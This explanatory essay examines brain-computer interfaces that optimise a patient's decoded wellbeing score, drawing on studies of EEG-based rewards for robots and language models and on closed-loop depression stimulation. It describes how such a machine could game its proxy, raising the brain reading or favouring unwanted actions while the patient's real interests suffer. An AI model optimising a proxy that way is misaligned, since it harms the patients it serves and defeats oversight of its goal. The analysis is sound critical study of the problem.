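# Optimising a patient's measured wellbeing: paternalism, brain signals and true preferences

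## What does it mean for a machine to optimise a patient's measured wellbeing?

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and passes it to a computer or other device. Its best-known use is to let people control devices by thought. A person who cannot move a hand imagines moving it, the computer recognises the pattern, and a cursor or robotic arm moves instead. Newer work uses the same recordings to estimate how well the person is doing, including whether they are tired, frustrated, absorbed in a task or low in mood. A machine can respond to this estimate by slowing down, simplifying a lesson, playing calmer music or sending a current into the brain. Its designers can also go further and give it the goal of raising the estimate.

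In that last case the machine optimises the patient's measured wellbeing. It raises a number computed from a brain recording, which may or may not rise when the patient's life goes better. How closely the two move together is partly a question for neuroscience and engineering, but the answer also depends on what makes a life go well and which of a person's wishes ought to count. The question also bears on paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choices, without consent, for that person's own good.

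### The loop

Machines of this kind run in a loop. *Closed-loop cognitive state control* (2026) gives the general pattern as sensing a bodily state, inferring a hidden condition from it, intervening, watching the response and updating the model. A system that researchers have actually built makes this easier to follow. *Neural and physiological data from participants listening to affective music* documents a brain-computer interface that estimates a listener's emotional state and plays computer-generated music to shift it, for example to calm the listener down. The recordings come from 19 healthy adults. The steps are these:

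1. Sensors record the body. Here they were electrodes on the scalp, which pick up the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG), together with sensors for skin conductance and heartbeat.
2. A decoder, which is a statistical model, turns the recording into an estimate such as "agitated" or "calm". Brains differ, so the researchers calibrated the system separately for each listener, using 40-second clips meant to lead from one emotional state to another.
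3. The estimate becomes a wellbeing score. Somebody has to decide which states count as good ones, and in the music system the target was a "more desirable" state. This step is easy to miss because it looks like part of the decoder. But no brain recording contains it. A designer puts it there.
4. The machine chooses an action, in this case the next piece of music.
5. The action affects the person, or fails to.
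6. The sensors make a new recording, and the machine can compare the score before and after.

Some machines with such a loop don't optimise anything. *Closed-Loop Neuromodulation for Brain Fatigue* (2026) contrasts simple "detect-then-stimulate" devices, which start a fixed programme whenever a reading crosses a threshold, with adaptive ones, which keep readjusting as the brain's state changes. A learning machine goes further than either. It treats the score as its reward, the number it is built to maximise, and learns by trial and error which actions increase it most.

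Let x be the brain recording at a given moment and D the decoder, so that the wellbeing score is W = D(x). The machine looks for the way of acting that maximises the expected total W₁ + W₂ + … + W_T, where T is the number of moments it takes into account. The patient enters this formula only through x, so any action that changes the recording in a way that raises the score counts as a success, whatever else it does to the patient. This makes the score a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. The designers also have to choose T, and a machine that adds up scores over one afternoon of physiotherapy may settle on quite different actions from one that adds them up over six months.

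### Changing the machine or stimulating the brain

Some of these machines change only their own behaviour. *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes NeuroChat, a working tutoring chatbot that estimates a learner's engagement from EEG and adjusts the difficulty, style and pace of its lessons. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), robot-control agents learned from error-related potentials, which are brief EEG responses to an event that a person perceives as a mistake. A decoder turned these responses into a reward, and agents trained on it did about as well as agents trained on detailed rewards that engineers had written by hand.

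Other machines act directly on the brain. In closed-loop stimulation, a device records brain activity and automatically adjusts its electrical stimulation in response. Doctors already use such devices to treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* (2026) reports that trials of deep brain stimulation for depression have had very uneven results, and argues that stimulation should ideally respond to changes in the patient's state.

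The difference matters because a stimulator acts on the brain, which also supplies the score, so it can change the reading while the patient's circumstances stay the same. An exoskeleton that slows down changes the patient's situation, and the patient then reacts to that change. In *Wired Emotions*, Steinert and Friedrich (2019) similarly distinguish monitoring feelings, influencing them from outside (with music or lighting, say) and stimulating them directly. They regard direct stimulation as the larger intervention because its effects may last longer and may be irreversible. They add that a patient may find it disturbing not to know whether a feeling arose naturally or came from the device.

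The distinction is less clear than it looks. The music system sends no current into the listener's head, so mechanically it belongs with the robots and chatbots, but it resembles a stimulator in that its whole purpose is to change how the listener feels.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

A machine meant to help someone needs to find out how well it is doing. It usually does this through explicit feedback, such as a rating, a word or a button press. Implicit feedback is a reaction that the machine detects without the person choosing to give it, such as a frown or a change in the EEG. Zander and Krol (2017) argue for implicit feedback on the grounds that ordinary ways of using a computer have too little bandwidth for people to pass on everything relevant.

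Giving ratings takes attention and usually requires patients to speak or move. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the neurons controlling voluntary muscles, can find it hard to show emotion, and Steinert and Friedrich suggest that brain-computer interfaces could restore that ability. Interfaces that need deliberate control are a poor substitute for an easy "yes" or "no", because they are slow and tiring. *Assistive Technologies for Individuals with a Disability from a Neurological Condition* (2025) cites a comparison among people with severe motor impairments in which eye-tracking was faster and easier to use than one such brain-computer interface, which also took more mental effort. Chen, Zhang and colleagues give an estimate that 15 to 30% of users never gain reliable control, even after extensive training.

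Implicit feedback requires none of this effort. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) explains that error responses arise involuntarily, so a machine can collect them without interrupting the task. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) proposes training software agents from near-infrared measurements of an observer's brain rather than EEG, though the work so far covers only the first step, classifying the signals.

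Involuntary measurement spares a tired patient the work of answering, but it also takes away the chance to decline. A patient asked to rate a treatment can think before answering, refuse to answer, or be polite about it, none of which is possible when brain activity supplies the rating. The final report on a German research project, DFG's *The Reality and Limitations of Implicit Control based on Passive Brain-Computer Interfacing*, states that people have very little control over their emotional states and cannot keep a computer from detecting and using them.

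### From a cursor to a collaborator

An interface that works this way is called a passive brain-computer interface. It interprets brain activity that the user produces without intending to control anything. Foresight Institute's *Thorsten Zander on How we could teach AI empathy using brain signals* credits the concept to Zander, a German researcher who set it out with Kothe in 2011. Early systems mostly mapped one momentary reading onto one response. In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*, Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016) investigated whether a computer could combine many small reactions to work out what a person wanted.

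The researchers had participants watch a cursor jump around a grid with a target marked in one corner. For calibration, the cursor made 600 random jumps. The researchers used each participant's EEG from the half-second after a jump to fit a decoder that separated moves straight towards the target from moves well away from it. For 16 people, they then used the decoder to steer the cursor. After each jump, the decoder classified the brain response as "correct" or "incorrect", and the computer raised or lowered the probability of moving in that direction again. The participants did not know that they had any influence on the cursor. On a four-by-four grid, a random cursor needed a median of 27 moves to reach the target and the brain-guided one needed 13. On a six-by-six grid, they needed 90 and 23. A simulated cursor programmed with the target's location needed 10 moves on the smaller grid and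 14 on the larger.

This is a small but complete optimisation loop, and it worked, but it is also a very easy case. Every participant had the same goal, a red dot on a screen, so there was no doubt about what they wanted. They also pressed a key to judge each jump as acceptable or not. The computer ignored the key presses, but making these judgements kept participants thinking about the exact question the decoder had to answer.

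Zander and colleagues were already considering larger uses, such as an electronic book that would rewrite its later pages according to what the reader seemed to enjoy, possibly without the reader knowing. They warned that such systems have their own agenda, which designers should keep from working against the user, and that relying on unconscious responses endangers informed consent.

Nine years later, Chen, Zhang and colleagues proposed a much bigger role for the machine in a position paper. They argue for moving from brain-computer interfaces to "brain-agent collaboration", in which an agent built on a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) interprets brain signals, asks questions, plans and acts as a partner. In one example, a stroke survivor uses a robotic exoskeleton. A conventional system would detect that the patient is imagining a movement and trigger a pre-programmed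 action. The proposed agent would also watch for neural markers of fatigue or frustration, and adapt the exercise if it found them.

Suppose the machine adapts the exercise by making it easier. The paper does not specify the direction of the change, but easing is the obvious response to a tired or frustrated patient, and it shows the problem most clearly. This scenario is an illustration, not a device that anyone in the paper built or tested. The proposal's stated aim is recovery, not comfort, and it requires that users keep supervisory control. The machine optimises measured wellbeing only if a designer rewards it for reducing the frustration reading.

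### What exists so far

Stroke rehabilitation systems are still some way from optimising a patient's measured wellbeing. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in mechanisms of neuroplasticity induced by multimodal closed-loop brain–computer interfaces*, review systems that detect an intention to move and respond by driving an exoskeleton or a robotic glove, or by stimulating the muscles electrically. Patients have used these systems in randomised trials, but most of the systems run on preset parameters, and adjusting to fatigue or attention remains a goal. *Sensor-driven control strategies for post-stroke shoulder rehabilitation exoskeletons* (2025) likewise treats assistance that varies with EEG signs of engagement as a possibility.

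Machines that respond to emotion exist, but mostly as small prototypes. Ehrlich, Agres and colleagues (2019), in *A closed-loop, music-based brain-computer interface for emotion mediation*, built one that turns a listener's estimated emotional state into music in real time. According to *Music in the loop* (2025), a review of the field, 11 people tested the music and only five tried the full loop. Those five could apparently steer the music on purpose by calling up emotions, which suggests the system was tracking something real. It also means people may be able to change a reading on purpose once they learn what drives it.

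There is even less evidence that reading emotions helps patients recover. *Emotion recognition and human-robot interaction* (2026) found ten studies in healthcare, rehabilitation and assistive technology. Only one involved a clinical population, people with hearing impairment. That study measured how accurately a classifier recognised four emotions, not whether anyone's therapy went better.

The parts of such a machine exist separately, as decoders for some mental states, robot-control agents that learn from brain responses, exoskeletons triggered by intention, and stimulators that adjust themselves. None of the systems described above learns over months to maximise a patient's wellbeing score.

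### Three gaps

Go back to the stroke patient. The decoder registers frustration and the exoskeleton makes the exercise easier. Was that help?

The patient may not have been frustrated. Muscle activity easily contaminates EEG, and someone straining to lift a weak arm produces plenty of it. Even a clean signal can have several causes. In *Salience versus valence in implicit cursor control*, Krol, Pawlitzki and colleagues (2019) followed up the cursor experiment with eight participants and found that the brain responses reflected partly how people valued a movement and partly how visually striking it was.

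Even if a machine correctly measures how a patient feels, feeling good is not the same as having a good life. Physiotherapy is often unpleasant for a reason. *Socially interactive agents for robotic neurorehabilitation training* explains that a rehabilitation robot should give enough help to prevent frustration but not so much that the patient slacks, and that it should leave some errors uncorrected, because the effort of correcting them helps the brain to reorganise. Similarly, in one trial in the stroke review by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, patients whose own intention to move triggered a robotic glove still showed signs of improvement 12 and 24 weeks later, while patients who had the glove alone showed no lasting effect. An exoskeleton that made a patient's afternoon calmer by taking over the work could leave the patient with a weaker arm.

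A patient's momentary reaction can differ from their reflective preference, which is the one they endorse after informed and unhurried thought. For example, a patient may loathe the eleventh repetition of an exercise but tell a therapist that evening that they want the next day's session to be just as hard. A decoder that only has data from the eleventh repetition cannot learn this preference.

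## Can a brain response tell a machine what the patient wants it to do?

Error-related potentials are brief EEG responses that appear when people notice their own mistake, learn that an answer was wrong, or watch a machine make an error. Engineers care mostly about the last case. If a robotic arm reaches for the wrong cup, a patient who cannot speak or point may still produce the response, and the arm's software could treat it as a cue to try something else. However, the same response can also follow events that are merely unexpected.

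The response is over in less than a second. Typically, the voltage over the top of the head dips about a quarter of a second after the event and then swings upwards. The swing is a few millionths of a volt, smaller than the brain's background activity, so researchers average the recordings of many events to see its shape. A machine that has to react to one event has only one recording, so it needs a decoder.

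*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* sets out a simple way of turning the response into a reward:

1. People watch a robot that sometimes does the wrong thing while an EEG cap records their brain activity. Researchers label each two-second stretch of the recording "error" or "no error", according to what the robot did.
2. They fit a decoder to the labelled stretches. Given a new stretch, it outputs p, the estimated probability that the person has just reacted to an error.
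3. The machine's reward for its latest move is r = 1 − p. If p is 0.9 the move earns 0.1, and if p is 0.2 it earns 0.8.
4. A learning algorithm combines this number with any other rewards, such as a bonus for finishing the task, and makes well-rewarded moves more frequent.

The reward is a score for a move the machine has already made. It doesn't indicate which move the person would have preferred, so the machine has to try others to find out.

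### Robots that learn from noticed errors

Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) showed in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* that a robot could learn this way from people watching it live. The robot had to learn which action each of a person's hand gestures called for. In a simulated version with seven participants, the decoder reached a balanced accuracy of 91%, which is the average of its success rates on errors and non-errors. A decoder that always output "no error" would score 50% on this measure, however rare errors were.

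*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* set a harder task, in which a simulated arm had to pick up a red can and carry it past several other objects. With only a reward for finishing and a penalty for collisions, the arm never succeeded in the last third of training. With an added hand-written reward for staying close to an ideal path, it succeeded 54% of the time. With the EEG reward instead of the hand-written one, it succeeded 39% of the time. The decoder was right in 70 to 90% of cases for most of the 12 people who supplied the EEG, but little better than chance for a few.

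None of those 12 people saw this arm. They had watched a real robot in an earlier experiment, and the researchers replayed the EEG recordings from that experiment while training the arm. So something other than a person watching the arm had to determine which of its moves counted as errors. The result is good evidence that a robot can learn from a reward as noisy as EEG, but the experiment didn't test whether the EEG would reflect what somebody wanted from this arm.

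An error response also doesn't show what was wrong. A patient may object to the cup that the arm is reaching for, or only to the arm's route towards it. In *Neural Value Alignment* (Xin Xu et al., August 2026), researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, and Microsoft Research Asia tried to separate these complaints. They recorded EEG from people watching an AI system work. One pattern appeared when the system pursued the wrong goal (a "reward prediction error") and another when it pursued the right goal in an unexpected way (a "state prediction error"). A decoder learned to distinguish the two. In the team's algorithm, the first pattern makes the machine search again for the goal, while the second makes it keep the goal and change its approach.

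In simulations, a machine using both signals adapted faster to a sudden change of goal than machines that used only one of them or relied on the person's behaviour. KAIST's announcement gives neither the number of participants nor the decoder's accuracy. The distinction would be useful to a patient, but it still depends on what the patient expects. When an exoskeleton withdraws its help halfway through a movement to make the patient work, it does the right thing in a way the patient may not expect, and a decoder of this kind could easily register "wrong method".

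### Surprise and danger

Surprise can sometimes be a good guide to what a person wants a machine to do. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) put people in a virtual-reality driving simulator behind a car that braked without warning. They recruited 32 healthy people and analysed data from 20, excluding the rest for motion sickness or lack of engagement. They measured the P3, a positive peak in the brain's electrical activity 300 to 500 milliseconds after an event, which grows with surprise and mental effort. It was larger when the drivers had to brake than when a computer braked for them.

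The researchers trained a small image-recognition network to predict, from the view of the road, whether a strong P3 would follow, and it was right 82% of the time. They then penalised a simulated self-driving car for getting into situations where the network predicted a strong P3. On the braking task, this car scored 79 out of 100. A car trained on ordinary human feedback, for which three people had answered 2,000 questions about which of two video clips they preferred, scored 66. This gap may be due to chance, because scores varied widely between training runs (the standard deviations were 31 and 39). Both cars did far better than one that learned by trial and error, which scored 16.

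The method works because surprise and danger go together in traffic. It didn't need to infer what the drivers wanted, since the researchers had told all of them to reach the destination quickly without crashing.

Other experiments use labels that don't come from the person's opinion. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, 25 people aged 19 to 27 watched or steered a simulated robot, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. They wore a headband that tracks blood flow by shining near-infrared light into the forehead, a method called functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS). Classifiers used the blood-flow data to sort the play into good and poor with an average F1 score of 67%, compared with about 50% for guessing. When they sorted it into good, poor and worst-case, the average was 46%, compared with about 33% for guessing. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that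 are correct with the share of real cases that the classifier finds.

The labels, however, recorded how well the agent was playing. If a viewer missed a blunder, or even admired it, the label was still "poor". Participants said some of the games were boring to watch, so a few may well have missed things. The classifiers may have picked up attention, tension or a verdict on the play, and we cannot tell which from these labels.

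### Liking and judgement

A person can find something surprising and still want it, so several groups have tried to decode liking more directly. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed ten healthy young adults computer-generated images beside the prompts that produced them, and had them press a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". The best decoder predicted the answer from EEG with 80.7% accuracy. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the prompt, and the image generator make a new image, whenever the decoder put the probability of satisfaction below 50%. With GPT-4o as the generator, the share of images people found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92%.

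This comes closer than the robot experiments to decoding what somebody likes, but the improvement is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues compared the final images only with the first attempts. The language model that rewrote the prompts was given both the original request and the flawed image, so it might have improved the picture without any brain signal. A fairer test would trigger the same number of rewrites at random.

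The accuracy figure also comes from easy cases. Participants rated every image twice in a row, and the researchers discarded trials in which participants changed their minds, so the decoder was never tested on mixed feelings. It used EEG recorded from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press. The intended users are people with conditions such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, and some of them can't press a button, so the system would have no press from which to locate that window.

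Even a decoder that detects liking may add nothing to what a machine could infer from the situation. In *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, researchers recorded the EEG of 21 people as they compared pairs of answers from AI models that handle both images and text. Existing reward models use only the answers to estimate which one people will prefer, and adding EEG did not improve their performance. Real EEG did better than random noise, so it contained some information about preference, but apparently little that the reward models lacked.

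Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, found a small gain from adding EEG to a text model. They reused recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. With text alone, the model picked the "preferred" sentence of a pair 79.3% of the time, compared with 82.9% when EEG was added and 75.4% when random noise was added. But the researchers had defined a positive review as preferable to a neutral or negative one, whatever the reader thought of it. The EEG therefore helped to identify positive sentences, not the sentences the 12 readers liked. When the researchers used the decoder's choices to train a language model, it learned to write praise, often even after a hostile opening.

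Moral agreement is closer to a considered judgement than any of this, but an attempt to decode it failed. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (2025) selected students with similar egalitarian views, showed them news clips on subjects such as racism and women's rights, and then displayed comments one word at a time. The last word determined whether these students would accept or reject the comment. In data from 13 students, the decoder separated morally loaded words from neutral ones with 78% accuracy. It could not separate agreement from disagreement, and beat chance for only one student. In a second task, it detected factual errors, such as the statement that a baby cat is a puppy, with 66% accuracy, but did worse on data held back for testing.

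Even the 78% may partly reflect the decoder detecting the reader's anticipation of a word rather than its moral content. The moral words always came last, after a short pause, while the neutral words came from elsewhere in the sentences.

If results like these carried over to patients, a machine could detect that something mattered to the patient without being able to tell whether the patient wanted more or less of it.

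### From brain activity to a mental state

All of these machines depend on a step that neuroscientists call reverse inference. Most experiments run forwards. Researchers put people into a mental state, for instance by showing them an error, and record the brain activity that follows. Reverse inference goes from "this activity occurs" to "this mental state is present". Russell Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, pointed out that the step is not logically valid, because other mental states may produce the same activity. It can still be good evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how good:

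P(error noticed | response) = P(response | error noticed) × P(error noticed) / P(response)

The forward experiment gives the first term on the right, the probability of the response when somebody notices an error. The denominator is the probability of the response from any cause, including a loud noise, a flash on the screen, or a correct move that nobody expected. If many things produce the response, observing it is weak evidence for any one of them. The P3 in the driving study is a clear example, since either surprise or effort will raise it.

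People who build decoders test each one on recordings it has not processed before and count how often it is right, which measures how reliable its inferences are. But such a test covers only the labels the researchers used and the alternatives they thought to include. A decoder that separates a robot's wrong moves from its ordinary correct ones may never have been tested on separating wrong moves from correct but startling ones.

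The test also covers only its participants, who in these experiments were mostly students and other healthy young adults doing short tasks. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, classifiers trained on some participants scored between 44 and 54% on others doing the same two-way task, where guessing would score 50%. Recalibrating them with a fifth of the new person's data raised the scores to between 52 and 57%. Such weak transfer between young adults gives little reason to assume that a decoder would transfer to a 70-year-old after a stroke, which may have damaged regions that help to generate the signal. A rehabilitation device would also have to keep working for weeks, whereas each of the fNIRS tasks lasted two to five minutes.

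### How many flagged errors are real?

A second consequence of Bayes' rule affects even a decoder that responds only to errors. Suppose an exoskeleton makes 1,000 moves and the patient considers 10% of them errors. The decoder correctly classifies 80% of the errors and 80% of the other moves.

| | Flagged as error | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct moves | 180 | 720 | 900 |
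| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 flagged moves are errors, or about 31%. The decoder is performing as advertised, but correct moves are nine times as common as errors, so wrongly flagging 20% of them produces more flags than catching 80% of the errors. An exoskeleton that halted at every flag would interrupt the patient 260 times, 180 of them unnecessarily.

The published accuracy figures don't reveal this problem, because researchers usually balance their data. Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of satisfying and unsatisfying images, and Zhuang and colleagues set their threshold for a strong P3 so that half the trials would pass it. With balanced data, 80% of the flags from the decoder in the table would be right. In *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the fNIRS work, the agent started to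 fail with a probability of about 0.3. If 30% of moves were errors, about 63% of the decoder's flags would be right.

The flags become less reliable as the exoskeleton improves. Once it has learned enough to make errors in only 2% of its moves, fewer than 8% of the flags will be right. A device that reacts to every flag would then mostly correct moves that were fine.

### Averaging noisy feedback

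Defenders of brain feedback reply that a learning machine doesn't have to rely on any single decoded brain response. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* reports that a robot arm improved even with the weaker decoders, and concludes that moderate but consistent accuracy is enough for training.

The arithmetic supports them. Suppose the exoskeleton uses the decoder from the table and tries two ways of supporting the patient's elbow, 25 times each. The patient notices an error every time it uses the bad way and never when it uses the good way. The decoder will flag the bad way about 20 times and the good way about 5 times, give or take 2. Any one flag could be mistaken, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. So the base rate, which matters a great deal when a device acts on each flag, matters much less when it compares how often different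 actions are flagged.

This needs enough tries, and a live experiment shows how hard they are to get. In *Neuroadaptive haptics* (2025), 14 participants wearing a virtual-reality headset and a special glove picked up virtual objects. A colour change signalled each grasp, either alone or together with a sound, a vibration or both. The participants rated how well each experience matched the real world, and the researchers trained a decoder on those ratings. It was right about 70% of the time. As in the robot studies, it decoded how well the experience fit expectations, but somebody might well prefer an unrealistic vibration.

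A learning program then tried to find the best of the four settings for each of eight participants, once from their ratings and once from their EEG. It stopped when it had chosen the same setting five times in a row, in several cases after 25 to 30 tries. With EEG it found the right setting for two of the eight people, the average expected from random guessing. With ratings it found the right setting for only three, so the EEG decoder can't explain all the errors. The researchers suspect that the program had too few tries, but they also warn that in longer sessions participants would tire and their opinions would shift. Ratings for two of the settings had already risen during the first part of the experiment.

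Averaging has a more basic limit. Write the reward that the machine records on its i-th try of an action a as

rᵢ = v(a) + b(a) + εᵢ

where v(a) is how much the patient wants the action, b(a) is a systematic error in the measurement, and εᵢ is random noise that is as likely to raise the reward as to lower it. Over n independent tries the noise largely cancels out. Its typical effect on the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many tries leave a tenth of the noise. The systematic error is the same on every try, and the average settles on v(a) + b(a), however long the machine continues.

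This is harmless if b is the same for all actions, because the machine only needs to rank them, but it does damage when b depends on the action. Suppose an exoskeleton can respond to a stumble by catching the patient abruptly or by letting the patient sway and recover. The patient wants the catch, but it is startling, and the decoder flags it 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the gentler response. After three or four stumbles the machine might still choose either, but after 500 it will reliably choose the gentler response, which the patient doesn't want.

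The sensitivity to visually striking movements that Krol, Pawlitzki and colleagues found in the cursor task is a bias of this kind. A stroke patient's dislike of an eleventh repetition is another, if the patient would keep that repetition on reflection.

Designers could still use error responses where the patient's goal is clear and a mistaken correction would do little harm, such as moving a cursor towards a target or perhaps choosing between two cups. For other uses, they have to find out how large b is for different actions. Further recordings of the same kind won't help because they all contain the same error, so the designers need an independent measure of what the patient wants. The obvious one is to ask the patient, but answers are hardest to get from the patients who would benefit most from the device.

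## Can brain activity measure how a patient feels?

Mood researchers ask patients to rate how they have been feeling, record their brain activity, and look for a feature of the recording that rises and falls with the ratings. Such a feature is called a mood biomarker (a biomarker is a bodily measurement that indicates a condition). It has to track something that changes much more slowly than an error response, because depression lasts for weeks and people recovering from it still have bad afternoons.

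### How researchers build a mood biomarker

The work usually goes like this:

1. Record brain activity for days or weeks. The most detailed recordings come from electrodes that surgeons place deep in the brain.
2. Collect symptom ratings over the same period. Patients mark a point on a line to show how depressed they feel, or a clinician interviews them and scores symptoms such as sadness, guilt and fatigue.
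3. Fit a decoder that predicts the ratings from the recordings, or that sorts recordings into "high symptoms" and "low symptoms".
4. Test the decoder on new recordings, ideally from a later month or a different person.

Everything after step 2 depends on the ratings. A decoder that is "90% accurate" agrees with a questionnaire 90% of the time, and nobody has a more direct measurement of mood to check it against.

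Some faults in the ratings carry over to the decoder and others don't. Let m be the patient's actual mood and y = m + e the rating, where e is whatever the rating gets wrong. Researchers choose the decoder D that makes the average squared gap between D(x) and y as small as possible. With enough data, the best decoder outputs the average rating that goes with each recording x:

D(x) = E[y | x] = E[m | x] + E[e | x]

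Random errors in a patient's ratings average out when a decoder is trained on many of them, as with repeated error responses, so the decoder can be steadier than any single rating. Training doesn't remove errors that accompany a particular brain state. Suppose a patient plays down her sadness whenever she is anxious, because she doesn't want to worry the doctor. If her anxiety also shows in the recording, the decoder learns to score her sadness as mild when she is anxious.

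Clinicians' ratings have known faults too. Alagapan, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation*, point out that patients' faulty recall distorts scores on the Hamilton scale, a standard clinical measure of depression. Bad nights and stressful weeks that have little to do with the illness also affect the scores.

### One patient in 2021

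Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, treated a 36-year-old woman who had been severely depressed since childhood. Neither combinations of antidepressants nor electroconvulsive therapy had helped her.

Surgeons first placed ten temporary electrodes in brain regions involved in emotion and left them there for ten days. The patient completed 335 symptom ratings in that time, which the researchers grouped into a high-symptom and a low-symptom state. They then compared 35 stretches of recording, each 15 minutes long. Gamma power (the strength of fast electrical rhythms) in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain involved in emotion, was enough alone to tell the two states apart with 77% accuracy. The researchers also tested small currents at different sites. Stimulating the ventral capsule and ventral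 striatum, an area involved in the brain's reward pathway, relieved her symptoms in 11 of 13 trials.

In a second operation, the surgeons implanted a stimulator that doctors already use for epilepsy, with one lead in the amygdala to record and one in the ventral striatum area to stimulate. The biomarker, amygdala gamma power, still tracked her symptoms with the new electrodes. Across 16 new ratings, it accounted for 68% of the variation in her scores on a six-item symptom scale.

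The researchers then programmed the device to deliver six seconds of stimulation, too weak for her to feel, whenever gamma power crossed a threshold. The device followed this fixed rule and did not learn. It detected the pattern 468 times a day on average, but the researchers capped the treatment at 300 bursts, or 30 minutes of current, a day so that evening stimulation wouldn't disturb her sleep.

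Before treatment she scored 33 on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, another standard measure of depression. After 12 days of stimulation she scored 14, and several months later she scored below 10, which counts as remission. About 3.5% of people with depression this resistant reach remission within a year under usual treatment.

Her recovery is limited evidence for the biomarker because Scangos and colleagues didn't compare the treatment with sham stimulation, or with the same number of bursts at random times. They also state that they didn't set out to test whether the treatment works. Better evidence is that the biomarker predicted her ratings again after the second operation. Over two months, the daily number of detections also followed her daily mood ratings more closely than chance would explain. These results come from one woman, and the researchers expected other patients to need their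 own biomarkers.

### A signal that several patients shared

Alagapan and colleagues treated ten people by stimulating the subcallosal cingulate, a region that earlier trials had also targeted, with devices that could also record there. After 24 weeks, nine of the ten had responded (their Hamilton scores had more than halved), and seven were in remission. The team had recordings from six of the patients.

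Five of these six had recovered fairly steadily. The researchers labelled their first four weeks of stimulation "sick" and their last four "stable response", and trained a decoder to tell the two apart. They trained it on four patients at a time and tested it on the fifth. Given one "sick" and one "stable" recording from the new patient, the decoder would correctly identify which was which about 87% of the time. The researchers then condensed the difference into a single number, which indicated the same state as the Hamilton scores in over 90% of weeks.

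Every "sick" recording came from the first month and every "stable" one from the last, so the decoder might have learned to detect anything that changes during five months with an electrode in the brain. The sixth patient is some evidence against this. This patient improved and then relapsed, and the signal went back up, even though the decoder had not been trained on this patient's data. The signal crossed the threshold in week 12, five weeks before the Hamilton score showed the relapse.

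That is the strongest argument for trusting a brain signal over a rating, but it rests on one relapse. The signal counts as an early warning only because the rating later showed the relapse too. If the patient had stayed well, the researchers would have had to call the signal a false alarm or tell someone who felt fine that they were ill.

The signal also moved towards "recovered" within a week after doctors raised the stimulation voltage, while the Hamilton scores showed no consistent change. The brain may improve before the patient notices, or the signal may partly reflect the stimulation itself. The researchers recorded with the current off, which rules out direct electrical interference but not after-effects in the tissue. Eight voltage changes are too few to show which explanation is right.

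The timing of a measurement can even reverse its meaning. In all five patients, low beta, one of the slower rhythms in the left cingulate, was weaker than before treatment in the first month of stimulation and stronger in the last. A machine that used this rhythm to evaluate its settings could rate them in opposite ways after one month and after six.

### Response rates and missing controls

Other groups have since reported recoveries. In *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers predict therapeutic outcomes in depression* (2025), half of 26 patients responded to stimulation of two deep brain areas, with everyone aware that the current was on. Patients with weaker theta rhythms (slow oscillations) in one of those areas tended to do better later. According to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2026), theta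 power there also correlated with the patients' depression symptoms and passing anxiety.

The newest results come from DeepAxtiv, a system that Zhejiang University in China unveiled on 24 November 2026. It chooses a stimulation site for each patient, converts brain activity into indicators of depressive symptoms and adjusts the current accordingly. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) reports that all six patients responded, five (83%) reached remission, and the effects appeared within one to eight weeks. The team compares this with an international average of 54% response and 41% remission, usually after one to two years.

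Luck alone is an unlikely explanation, because if the true response rate were 54%, all six patients would respond in only about one in 40 such trials. But the trial had no control group, and the team has neither published a paper nor disclosed which rating scale it used. In one patient, symptoms changed markedly when the stimulation was switched off and eased when it came back on. This is better evidence, although there is no report that the patient was unaware of the switching. None of these figures measure how accurately DeepAxtiv reads symptoms.

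Controls matter a great deal here. In a sham condition, patients have the implant but receive no current and don't know it. Krystal, Chang and colleagues, in *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, summarise the two largest sham-controlled trials, both of which used continuous stimulation at one fixed site. They fit badly with the uncontrolled results:

| Study | Patients | Responded | Comparison |
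|---|---|---|---|
| Ventral capsule trial of 2015, in Krystal and colleagues | 29 | 20% | 14% with sham |
| Subcallosal cingulate trial of 2017, in Krystal and colleagues | 90 | 20% | 17% with sham |
| Alagapan and colleagues | 10 | 90% | None |
| Trial of 2025, open-label phase | 26 | 50% | None |
| DeepAxtiv, in Inside BCI | 6 | 100% | None |

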